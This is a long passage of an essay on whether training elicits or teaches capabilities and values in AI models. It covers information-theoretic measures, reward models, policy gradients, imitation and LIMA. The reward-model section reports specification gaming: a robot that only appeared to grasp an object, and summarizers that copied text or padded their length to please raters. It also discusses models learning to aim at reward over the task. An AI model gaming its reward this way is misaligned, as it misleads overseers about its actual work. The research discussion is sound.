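Alice sends Bob the labels for training the uninformed model in 550 bits. Once the model is trained, she would need only 100 bits to send another 1,000 labels. Bob no longer needs the other 450 bits from her because the model's weights now supply that information.

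Elicitation shows up as a large improvement for very few bits. A low EDL alone does not indicate elicitation, because a model that learned nothing also has a low EDL, as does one that sorted the descriptions well from the start.

### What the count picks up

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show what affects EDL. In one, the labels are random, as if a supervisor had labeled 1,000 fund descriptions by tossing a coin. A large network can memorize every label, but this does not help it predict the next toss, so its loss is about 1 bit on each label when it first sees it. Its final loss on new descriptions is still at least 1 bit, so its EDL is zero (or negative, if memorizing has made it overconfident). EDL therefore measures only learning that helps the model with new examples, not effort or memorized labels.

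A model can identify what its supervisor wants from a single label if it already has the right idea among a few candidates. Suppose pretraining has left a model with eight equally plausible ideas of what the supervisor wants, and each implies a different grade for a certain fund description. The model gives the correct grade a one-in-eight chance, so the label provides 3 bits of information. That label eliminates seven of the eight ideas, and from then on the model predicts every grade correctly. Three bits can be enough because the model only has to select among things it can already do, whereas the learner with 65,536 possible rules needed 16 bits.

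Donoway and colleagues also suggest that a yes-or-no label could eliminate many hypotheses while adding only 1 bit to EDL. This does not seem right for the ideal learner they describe. If only one of eight equally likely rules predicts "misleading", the learner gives that label a one-in-eight chance, so the label adds 3 bits when it appears. For such a learner, the number of bits a label adds equals the uncertainty it removes. Elicitation adds few bits because little uncertainty remains, and because the bits are added only once for an improvement that lasts.

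Other competences have many separate parts. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways for a fund description to mislead, such as a flattering name or a distorted graph, and the model must see an example of each before it can handle that kind. An unfamiliar trick costs it 1 bit and a familiar one costs nothing. The first label then adds very little to EDL. Alice pays 1 bit for it, but the model now knows only one trick in 100, so it would still pay 0.99 bits on an average new description. It has absorbed just 0.01 bits that help with new examples. Lessons become worth more as the model comes to know more of the tricks, until most new examples repeat what it knows:

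| Labels | EDL with 100 tricks to learn | Per label | Per label if the model needs only 1 bit in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 bits | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 9 bits | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 180 | 54 bits | 0.30 | 0.006 |
| 500 | 96 bits | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| 1,000 | 100 bits | 0.10 | 0.001 |

EDL per label peaks at about 1.79 labels per trick, when training has covered roughly 83 of the 100 tricks. Besides total EDL, researchers can therefore check how EDL per label changes as labels are added. It can rise before it falls when training teaches, but it falls from the start when training elicits.

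The answer format can disguise that sign. If the supervisor's labels always read "The answer is: fair" and the model initially predicts a single word, the unfamiliar format will raise its loss on the first few labels, regardless of what it knows about funds. The model quickly learns the format, and EDL per label drops. A researcher who stopped there might conclude that training was eliciting existing knowledge, when the model had not yet begun to learn what misleads people. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the word that carries the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

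A learner with the right inductive bias may also need only a few bits from the labels, which is a further reason for caution. The tank program, for example, might have needed very few photographs to learn to detect brightness, even if it could not tell a bright photograph from a dark one before training. A low EDL means the labels contributed little. To find out whether earlier learning supplied the rest, researchers need to compare models that differ only in what they learned earlier.

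### Giving a model the prior knowledge

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes that comparison by applying EDL to real language models. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the capability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

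On its own, this pattern might only mean that some tasks are easier than others. In a controlled test, Donoway and colleagues therefore first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with operator symbols, and then measured how much information it needed for a task that depended on that skill. Teaching the skill first cut the amount by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also changed the curve of EDL per label from the shape typical of teaching to the shape typical of elicitation. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should.

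This is some of the best evidence on the bootstrapping objection as it applies to competences. Prior knowledge made a task far easier to learn, but models without it could learn too. A defender of the objection might reply that a model that had never seen multiplication still knew about digits, and perhaps about addition. That is probably true, but a defender who says this has given up the claim that a learner must already have what it is supposed to learn, and is left with the undisputed claim that learning has to start from something.

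### How few numbers have to change

Another way to limit what training can add is to let it change very few of a model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes up 16 bits, 100 of them can store at most 1,600 bits, which is too few to hold a general competence in reading or mathematics. Most of what the improved model could do must have been in the parameters that training did not change.

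In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning that changed only 13 numbers raised its score from 76% to 91%. Those numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as 26 letters of plain text.

Some of that gain may have come from learning the answer format. In the paper's second set of experiments, with a different set-up, the untrained model already scored 88% on the same benchmark. But training the 13 numbers also helped on harder problems, raising the model's average over six mathematics tests from 40% to 50%, about two thirds of the gain from training every weight. Morris and colleagues mention earlier evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would fit the idea that the training elicited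 an ability the model already had.

The number of parameters a model needs also depends on how it learns. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the score reached only 83%. They attribute this to irrelevant details in the written solutions, such as wording, which a model imitating them has to learn along with the mathematics. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, but that bit indicates whether the answer was right. The failure of a small update under one training method therefore does not show that the model lacked the competence.

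*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a chosen score. The program may contain a prompt, compressed training data or new weights, so the measure doesn't depend on a single method. None of the three pretrained models in the study scored above 30% on GSM8K without help, but a program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, brought Olmo3-32B to 72%.

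The smaller Olmo3-7B shows where such a competence comes from. Starting from random weights, none of the methods got it above 1.1%. After pretraining it could reach 67.6%, but its best result required a program of about 5 million bits. Once its developers had finished training it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little further difference. (The developers had included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of this.)

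The 5 million bits fit poorly with a sharp division between eliciting and teaching. They are far more than a hint, but very little compared with the terabytes of pretraining data without which the same methods achieved almost nothing. It seems better to treat latency as a matter of degree and state how much information it takes to elicit a competence.

No general procedure can calculate the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can only report the shortest they found. Finding a short program proves that a competence was easy to reach, but finding only a long one is much weaker evidence that it was hard to reach, because a shorter program may exist.

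### Half-known facts

The experiments so far concern skills, and a model may already have parts of a skill before training. Facts that nobody could work out are a clearer case of teaching. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 medical terms and their catalogue numbers. For example, ataxia, a loss of coordination, is HP:0001251 in a standard list of human symptoms. Before training, the model gave the correct number for 22 of the 800 terms.

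The researchers also asked the untrained model for each term's number 50 times, with some randomness in its answers. If it gave the correct number at least once, they counted the fact as latent. A lucky guess is very unlikely with numbers like these, so this test avoids the problem with two-way labels. The model learned latent facts after an average of 2.9 passes through the training data, and the others after 11.4. Among the latent facts, it needed 1.0 pass for those it had recalled in at least 10% of the samples, and 3.4 for the rest. Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor of learning speed after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and numbers appeared in medical literature.

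By the twentieth pass, the model had learned 98% of the latent facts and 70% of the others. The 70% is evidence against the view that training can only bring out what is already there. Some of those facts may have been weakly present before training, since 50 samples often miss something the model would recall one time in 100. But the more weakly a fact was present, the less there was for training to bring out. Performance should be measured throughout training because a final score would not show that the model learned the two groups at different speeds.

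The results for facts outside the training set seem to support the objection much more. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second catalogue, which covers genes, and tested it on 379 other terms that it had got wrong. It answered 22 of them (5.8%) correctly at some point, and nearly all of these were among the about 40 terms for which it had latent knowledge. This is unsurprising, because the number for one gene function doesn't determine the number for another, so the examples contained no information about the missing facts.

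Unlike entries in a catalogue, examples of a value carry information about other cases. Examples of misleading fund descriptions carry information about other misleading descriptions because the same considerations make them misleading. But if a developer teaches a model a list of unconnected verdicts, the list is more like a catalogue, and we should expect the model to get new cases right mainly where it had already partly learned the answer. The study used one model and one set of training settings, so its figures may not apply to other systems.

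### From labels to conduct

EDL has limits even for competences. It depends on the training algorithm as well as on the model and the data. If the informed model trained with much smaller updates, its loss might fall evenly from 1.0 to 0.1 over 20 examples instead of dropping almost at once. Its EDL would then be 9 bits instead of 1, although it knew just as much beforehand. Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as informative, because some procedures do extract more from the same data, but it means that comparisons between models must use the same training procedure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) takes a related approach to estimating what a learner with limited computation extracts from data.

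EDL also doesn't distinguish between the ways a model can predict the labels. If every honest description in both the training and the test data is formal, a model can reach a low final loss by learning about formality, and EDL will count those bits as generalizable. Rare cases also have little effect on EDL. A rule that applies to one description in 50 and saves 1 bit each time adds only about 0.02 bits per example to the average improvement, however much harm those descriptions do.

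For alignment, the larger gap is between how well a model can label misleading descriptions and how it uses that ability. If a model learns 450 bits about which descriptions mislead, its EDL is the same whether it then avoids writing misleading descriptions or writes more convincing ones.

To measure a disposition, a researcher would have to score what the model does when nobody asks for the value. The researcher could give it ordinary writing tasks that never mention honesty. Before the model trains on each task, the researcher would sample several of its descriptions and have a reliable judge count the candid ones. The candid share gives a loss, which is 2.3 bits for a model that is candid 20% of the time and 0.15 bits for one that is candid 90% of the time. The rest of the calculation is the same as before.

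If the model trains on complete model answers, Alice has to send Bob every word of them, and most of those words have nothing to do with candour. Counting only the judge's verdict isolates the value, but the total no longer measures how much information it takes to send the training data. The idea fits reinforcement learning better, because the verdict could itself be the reward. However, Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to reinforcement learning needs more work.

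The final loss would also have to be measured in situations that differ from those in training. Ordinary EDL tests the model on more examples from the same source, but a disposition should extend to loans and insurance, to cases where candour loses a sale, and to occasions when no rater seems to be reading. If the model became candid about funds but went back to 20% elsewhere, its loss there would be 2.3 bits again. The calculation could then give a negative result, a sign that what the model learned applied only to the situations in its training.

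Even a small positive number would be ambiguous. The model might have had a latent disposition to be candid, or it might only have recognized candour and had a general habit of following whatever pattern its examples seemed to show. The multiplication experiment suggests a way to find out. Researchers could start with three copies of a model that neither recognizes misleading descriptions nor tends to avoid them, then teach one only to recognize them, train another to be candid in an unrelated field, and leave the third unchanged. They would then give all three the same training in candour about funds and count the bits each needed. If the copy taught only recognition needed as many bits as the unchanged copy, recognition would be contributing little to the disposition. If it needed a hundredth as many, recognition would be contributing most of what the disposition requires.

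## Reward models and reinforcement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses different networks to recognize a value and to act on it. The reward model learns to score outputs as the supervisor would. The policy, the model that customers will eventually use, learns to produce outputs that score well. What each network could do before training therefore has to be considered separately.

### From choices to scores

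The procedure starts with comparisons in which the policy writes two descriptions of the same fund and a supervisor picks the fairer one. She has to recognize the fairer description, but she doesn't have to define fairness or be able to write a fair description herself. The policy doesn't have to recognize anything yet. It only has to write descriptions that differ in fairness, because otherwise her choices carry no information about fairness.

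The reward model gives each description a score, *r*. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts a pair of scores into a prediction of her choice:

P(A preferred to B) = e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> / (e<sup>*r*(A)</sup> + e<sup>*r*(B)</sup>)

Only the difference between the scores matters, as with chess ratings. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance that she will pick A is 50%. If A leads by 1, it is 73%, and if A leads by 3, it is 95%. The loss on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to her choice. Gradient descent lowers the loss by raising the score of the description she picked and lowering the score of the other. The size of the change is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the description she rejected, so a choice that the model gave a 95% probability moves the scores a tenth as much as one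 it gave 50%.

The reward model can start out unable to tell fair descriptions from misleading ones, but it needs a hypothesis space that includes the difference and an inductive bias that doesn't favour a rival rule, such as preferring the longer description.

In the last step, the policy writes new descriptions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model now recognizes good descriptions, but the policy still has to produce them.

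### The backflip experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used this procedure to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. They wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognize the right behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. The robot, Hopper, has a single jointed leg, so nobody can show it how to move.

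The policy began with random weights, so the first clips showed the robot moving randomly. One of the researchers watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip that came closer to a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the policy learned from the reward model, and the researcher was shown new clips as the robot's movements changed. After about 900 comparisons, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula for backflips by hand, and the robot trained on it flipped less elegantly.

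The experiment refutes the conceptual version of the objection as a general claim about learning. Neither network had any prior training on descriptions or examples of gymnastics. In simulations like this one, an episode often ends when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed those endings too. They didn't separately test how accurately the reward model could identify backflips, but the policy learned to do them from the reward model's scores alone.

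A defender of the conceptual version could answer that a backflip was in the reward model's hypothesis space all along. This is true, and the model could not have learned it otherwise. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes teaching Hopper a double backflip from 300 comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because it could not represent how many times the robot had already turned. But as with Fodor's argument, being able to represent a concept is much less than having it.

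The criterion version of the objection still holds, because the person who compared the clips already knew what a backflip was. When supervisors' recognition is poor, the learner acquires their mistakes. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), people comparing summaries were told only to check them for accuracy. They preferred sentences copied from the original, and the models learned to copy. The raters in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* tended to prefer longer summaries, so the models wrote summaries of the maximum length.

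The supervisor also has to keep recognizing the value as the policy changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, an agent playing *Pong* sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had learned part of the goal from early play and had no examples of the agent's later behavior.

### Values that come with the reward model

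Developers now usually build a reward model from a language model instead of starting with random weights, so the reward model begins with many concepts and some preferences among them.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) studied ten leading reward models built from two families of language model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Each reward model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, the one built from Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the one built from Llama to variations of "Freedom". Across 54 such questions, the Llama group leaned towards words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills",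 and the Gemma group towards words about relationships. The original language models showed the same difference before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built from Qwen, a third family, still differed from the other two at that point. A gap also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

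Both models changed during training. The one built from Gemma came to score "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the one built from Llama moved towards "families" and away from "accuracy". This makes inductive bias a more likely explanation of the result than the idea that training can only bring out values a model already has. Few comparisons of chatbot answers depend on whether love matters more than freedom, so the data left that question mostly open and the pretrained model's leanings determined the answer. Developers can therefore expect examples to override a model's earlier leanings only on points the examples cover.

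### The behaviour has to occur first

A perfect reward model is no help if the policy never does anything worth rewarding. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, called this a "deadly circularity" in *Learning and Memory*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind*. He argued that you have to be able to do something before anyone can reward you for it. Ivan Pavlov didn't face this problem because his dogs only had to connect new signals with things they already did. B. F. Skinner showed that rewarding an animal's new behaviour makes it more frequent, but Minsky thought this didn't explain how brains come up with new behaviour.

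The mathematics of reinforcement learning contains the same difficulty. Write π(*y*) for the probability that the policy produces output *y*, and *r*(*y*) for its reward. The average reward is *J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*), summed over all possible outputs. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights so that *J* rises fastest:

∇*J* = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*)

The last factor is the change in the weights that would make *y* more likely. Each output's influence is proportional to how often the policy produces it. There are too many possible texts to sum over, so the algorithm averages *r*(*y*) ∇log π(*y*) over a sample of outputs, and any output outside the sample contributes nothing.

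Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for a candid fund description and 0 for any other, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of being candid. The chance that a run of 10,000 attempts includes no candid description is 0.999999<sup>10,000</sup>, or 99%, so the run would most likely produce nothing to reinforce. The policy would need about 693,000 attempts to have an even chance of writing at least one. If the starting rate were one in a thousand, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten candid descriptions.

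The difference between never and rarely is especially sharp in GRPO, a common algorithm that judges each attempt against others at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt fails, every attempt is exactly average, and the reward pushes the weights nowhere. But if one attempt in 16 succeeds, it gets a weight of about +3.9, while each failure gets −0.26. (Even some successes don't guarantee learning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes tasks that models failed to learn although they were sometimes rewarded.)

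An output that starts with a low probability can end with a high one. Developers often penalize a policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Christian and colleagues give the ideal solution under this penalty, in which each output's final probability is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is the reward and β sets how much it counts against drift. An output that starts out a million times less likely than its rival overtakes it if β*r* is 14 higher. But the policy has to produce the output during training before training can raise its probability.

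### Ways round the circularity

Hopper learned to flip through shaping, which means rewarding partial progress. A robot that moves at random is very unlikely to do a complete backflip, but some of its clips show more backward rotation than others, and a person can prefer those. Raters also used shaping in *Enduro*, a racing game in which an agent rarely overtakes another car by chance. They rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the real score with a comparable algorithm.

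In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested shaping on a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model had to write small programs that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry, in a programming language the researchers had invented. It solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with a pass-or-fail reward didn't improve it. Partial credit for each test case a program passed let the model start learning, but with this reward alone, progress levelled off with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 steps, and then its success rate rose sharply to nearly 100%.

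Shaping requires a supervisor who can recognize partial progress, which may take more understanding than recognizing the target behavior. For example, a supervisor who rewards any mention of risk in a fund description could end up with a model that adds the same generic disclaimer to every description.

Another solution is to show the model some successes before reinforcement begins. In Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, small language models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, dropping any ten. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. All the models in the table could do each operation almost perfectly by itself. The figures are success rates on problems that combine two to four operations, before and after the same reinforcement learning:

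| Training before reinforcement | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% |

In the first row, Qwen had every skill it needed but learned nothing because it never combined them. Gemma looked equally unable to solve the test problems, but Qu later found that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems when given 64 attempts at each. Those few successes were apparently enough for the reward to reinforce.

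Cai and colleagues used the same idea on harder mathematics. They found problems that a model could barely solve, or just failed to solve, in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them before returning to reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the share of test problems the models could solve within 256 attempts had risen by 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by half a point with reinforcement learning alone. Demonstrations require someone who can already produce the behaviour, so they could not have taught Hopper to flip.

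The remaining solution is to reinforce related behavior and rely on generalization. Suppose that a candid description has to do six things, such as naming the main risk and stating the fees, and that the policy does each of them one time in ten. If they are independent, it does all six once in a million attempts. If training on each one separately raises its success rate to nine in ten, the chance of a fully candid description rises to 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or 53%, even though no fully candid description ever earned a reward.

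In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on single operations in made-up systems of algebra, then tested them on problems that needed two to five. Success rates on the longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on an arithmetic puzzle could also use arrangements of steps that did not appear in training.

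This assumes that the new behaviour is made up of parts the model can already sometimes manage, and that the model will combine them when needed. Qu's Qwen model did not combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved the skills it targeted but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a different strategy. A developer training a value would be betting that candour about used cars and flats carries over to funds, which depends on whether the model treats candour as the same thing in each case.

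### Does reinforcement add abilities?

Since 2025, researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes solutions that the base model already had more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using a measure called pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Models trained by reinforcement did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

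Training can raise a model's score with one attempt per problem while lowering its score with many attempts. In a hypothetical case with two problems, the base model solves each 10% of the time. After training, it solves one 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its score rises from 10% to 45% with one attempt, but falls from almost 100% to 50% with 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base models were just guessing. They read the solutions to 25 school problems that one base model rarely got right, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The base model was also quite likely to write the solutions that the trained models gave. They concluded that current reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base model could do.

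Other work supports these findings. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Before training, the model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a better method of sampling answers from a base model, which nearly matched reinforcement learning without further training.

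One reply was that the training runs had been too short. NVIDIA's ProRL models, which trained for much longer, reportedly learned to solve puzzles on which their base model did badly. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested these models with up to thousands of attempts per question. Longer training let the models solve some new questions, but they lost more than they gained. The second version solved 48 questions that its base model could not, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, longer training raised success with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved everything when given 2,048 attempts. On three other tasks, the first version stayed ahead of the base model however many attempts the researchers allowed.

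Sun and colleagues' puzzles are stronger evidence for new abilities. The untrained model failed 12,800 times in a row (128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles), which implies that its success rate was below about one in 4,000. Training raised that rate to nearly 100% without showing the model a single solution. Wang and colleagues' results are less clear. They count a model as lacking an ability if it fails 128 times, but a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will solve the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. Such a model would probably fail its first 128 attempts but succeed within 1,000.

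As Wu and colleagues note, a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero. So does a network with random weights. If a solution counts as the base model's own whenever its probability is above zero, no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can ever add one. The claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing new is therefore meaningful only for a given number of attempts that somebody could actually make.

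Qu suggests that the two sides have mostly been studying different situations. If a model already finds complete solutions now and then, reinforcement makes them common. If it has the parts but rarely combines them, reinforcement can teach the combination, provided a few successes turn up or someone supplies them. If it lacks some of the parts, it usually needs other training first. *Select and Improve* (2026) fits the first case. A model that had learned to reason both forwards and backwards learned through reinforcement when to use each, whereas models that knew only one way stopped improving at about 50% or 60% on the harder problems. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026), skills that a model rarely used before reinforcement were still rare afterwards. On the other side, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports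 that 13 features inside a model played no detectable part in its reasoning early in training but a significant part by the end.

Most of these experiments used fairly small models and tasks that could be checked automatically. Still, the production version of the objection seems right about a single update but wrong about a whole training run. An update can reinforce only what the policy has just produced, but it also changes the policy, so later samples can include outputs that the earlier policy could not have produced. Hopper's first policy could not do gymnastics, and sampling from it repeatedly without updating it would not have changed that. How far a run can get depends on whether there is a series of small improvements, each likely enough to occur and good enough for the supervisor to notice. Yue and colleagues' results show that pass-or-fail training on mathematics often doesn't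 provide such a series.

### Reward and the goals a model learns

Even if reinforcement produces a candid model, it may still not be clear what goals the model has. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that it is generally a mistake to assume, as people often do, that a system trained on reward will want reward. In the policy gradient, reward is a number that multiplies a change to the weights, and the policy needn't represent that number or care about it. Turner wrote that reward "chisels" ways of thinking into a network. For example, if a robot earns a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the updates strengthen whatever led it to do so, such as noticing rubbish and heading for the bin.

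He also rejected the argument that training selects for high reward and must therefore produce systems that pursue it. By that reasoning, natural selection would have made people care about genetic fitness. If reward always came with a clean floor during training, training selected for wanting clean floors as strongly as for wanting reward.

One critic answered that raters make mistakes, and whenever they do, a policy that aims at reward will score higher than one that aims at the task. The critic concluded that gradient descent should come to favour aiming at reward if the model understands its situation well enough. Defenders of Turner's view replied that this can happen only if the model tries seeking reward during training, and a model that already cares about clean floors might avoid trying it. Turner conceded in 2025 that he had not foreseen how pretraining would affect the argument.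 A language model has been trained on text about reward and training before its own reinforcement begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement can strengthen.

Turner's account helps answer the motivational version of the objection, because it explains how training can change what a system pursues without appealing to anything the system already wants. But it also suggests a production version for motives. When different motives would lead to the same candid description, the update tends to strengthen whichever motive produced it. If concern for customers never influences what the model writes, it is hard to see how reward would strengthen that concern.

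The parallel is not exact, since an update doesn't have to work through an existing motive. Turner's original essay described reward as reinforcing the computations that led to it, but he later revised this because reward can do more than strengthen what is already there. Hopper's network started with random weights and no motives, and it still acquired a stable tendency to flip.

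## Imitation

A developer who wants candid fund descriptions can write them herself and train the model to imitate them, without waiting for the model to produce one. Demonstrations therefore avoid the production version of the objection.

### What the model copies

In supervised fine-tuning, each example consists of a prompt *x* and a demonstrated response *y*, made up of the tokens *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The loss is

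*L* = −Σ log π(*y*<sub>*t*</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

During this training, as in pretraining, the model predicts each token from the text before it, and gradient descent raises the probability of the token the demonstrator used. The model generates no text of its own.

The loss summed over the whole response is −log π(*y*), so each update moves the weights along ∇log π(*y*). The policy gradient multiplies this term by π(*y*), but imitation does not, so a description that the model would have written once in a million attempts affects the weights the first time the model trains on it.

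Suppose a demonstration reads "The fund returned 9% a year, but it lost a third of its value in 2022", and a model trained on sales copy gives "but" a probability of 2% after the comma. That token alone adds 5.6 bits to the loss. The rest of the warning may then be fairly easy to predict. Although "but" is the point of the example, the loss counts commas and stock phrases in the same way. The model therefore copies the demonstrator's length and tone along with her candour.

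The text also leaves out her reasons. She may have mentioned the bad year to avoid giving customers a false impression, or because her firm requires one next to every figure for returns. If both rules lead to the same thousand descriptions, a model can follow either and reach the same loss. But if a fund has never had a bad year and charges ruinous fees, only the first rule calls for mentioning the fees, and the model's inductive bias determines what it writes.

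### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case that imitation only elicits what a model has already learned. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align it. They fine-tuned a LLaMa model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with responses, three quarters of them from online forums and how-to articles, without reinforcement learning.

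Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of the leading assistants of April 2023. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as DaVinci003's 65% of the time. DaVinci003 is an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. LIMA could hold a conversation even though its training set contained none, and adding 30 examples of dialogue made it much better at this.

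LIMA's most relevant result for values is how it handled harmful requests. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed it how to refuse one. It still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, though to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it failed more often when the intent was implicit. Thirteen examples can't convey what counts as harm, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the base model. The examples made refusal a common response to obvious danger, but LIMA was still unreliable when it had to infer the danger.

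A prompt can have some of the same effects without any training. In a method called URIAL, the developer puts an explanation of the task and a few worked examples before the user's question, and a base model then follows instructions. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared ways of adapting a model, prompts of this kind were the best of the very short programs, although the gains were modest. The weights stay the same, so the examples cannot have added a competence to them, which makes this a very clear case of elicitation. But the good conduct lasts only as long as the prompt is present, so it is a poor example of acquiring a disposition.

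Critics said the hypothesis was too vague to test. Some took it to predict that a few examples would bring a model close to its best performance, but found that on many tasks models kept improving with much more training. According to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), earlier work had shown only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree. The paper counted knowledge as superficial if a pretrained model could use it after training changed only the output layer, which turns the model's internal activity into probabilities for tokens. It found that reasoning tasks needed more than this superficial knowledge.

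Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that changing only the output layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, because other methods reached higher scores with shorter programs. They restate the hypothesis as the claim that a short program can make a pretrained model perform well on many hard tasks. For example, a program of less than 500 bytes raised Olmo3-7B's score for translating English into French from 23 to 34 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

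The critics still have a point about the best attainable performance. After pretraining, the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3 needed a program of about 50 billion bits to reach its highest score on school mathematics. Writing out all its weights takes roughly as many bits. A few examples can bring a large first improvement with a short program, but the remaining improvement may require a far longer one.

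Even where the hypothesis holds, it supports the bootstrapping objection less than it seems to. If a few thousand bits can make a scrupulous adviser the base model's default, a similar number could presumably make a con man the default. Both were latent in the model, so the training examples, rather than what the model had before training, explain why it ended up honest.

### Fine-tuning's share of a response

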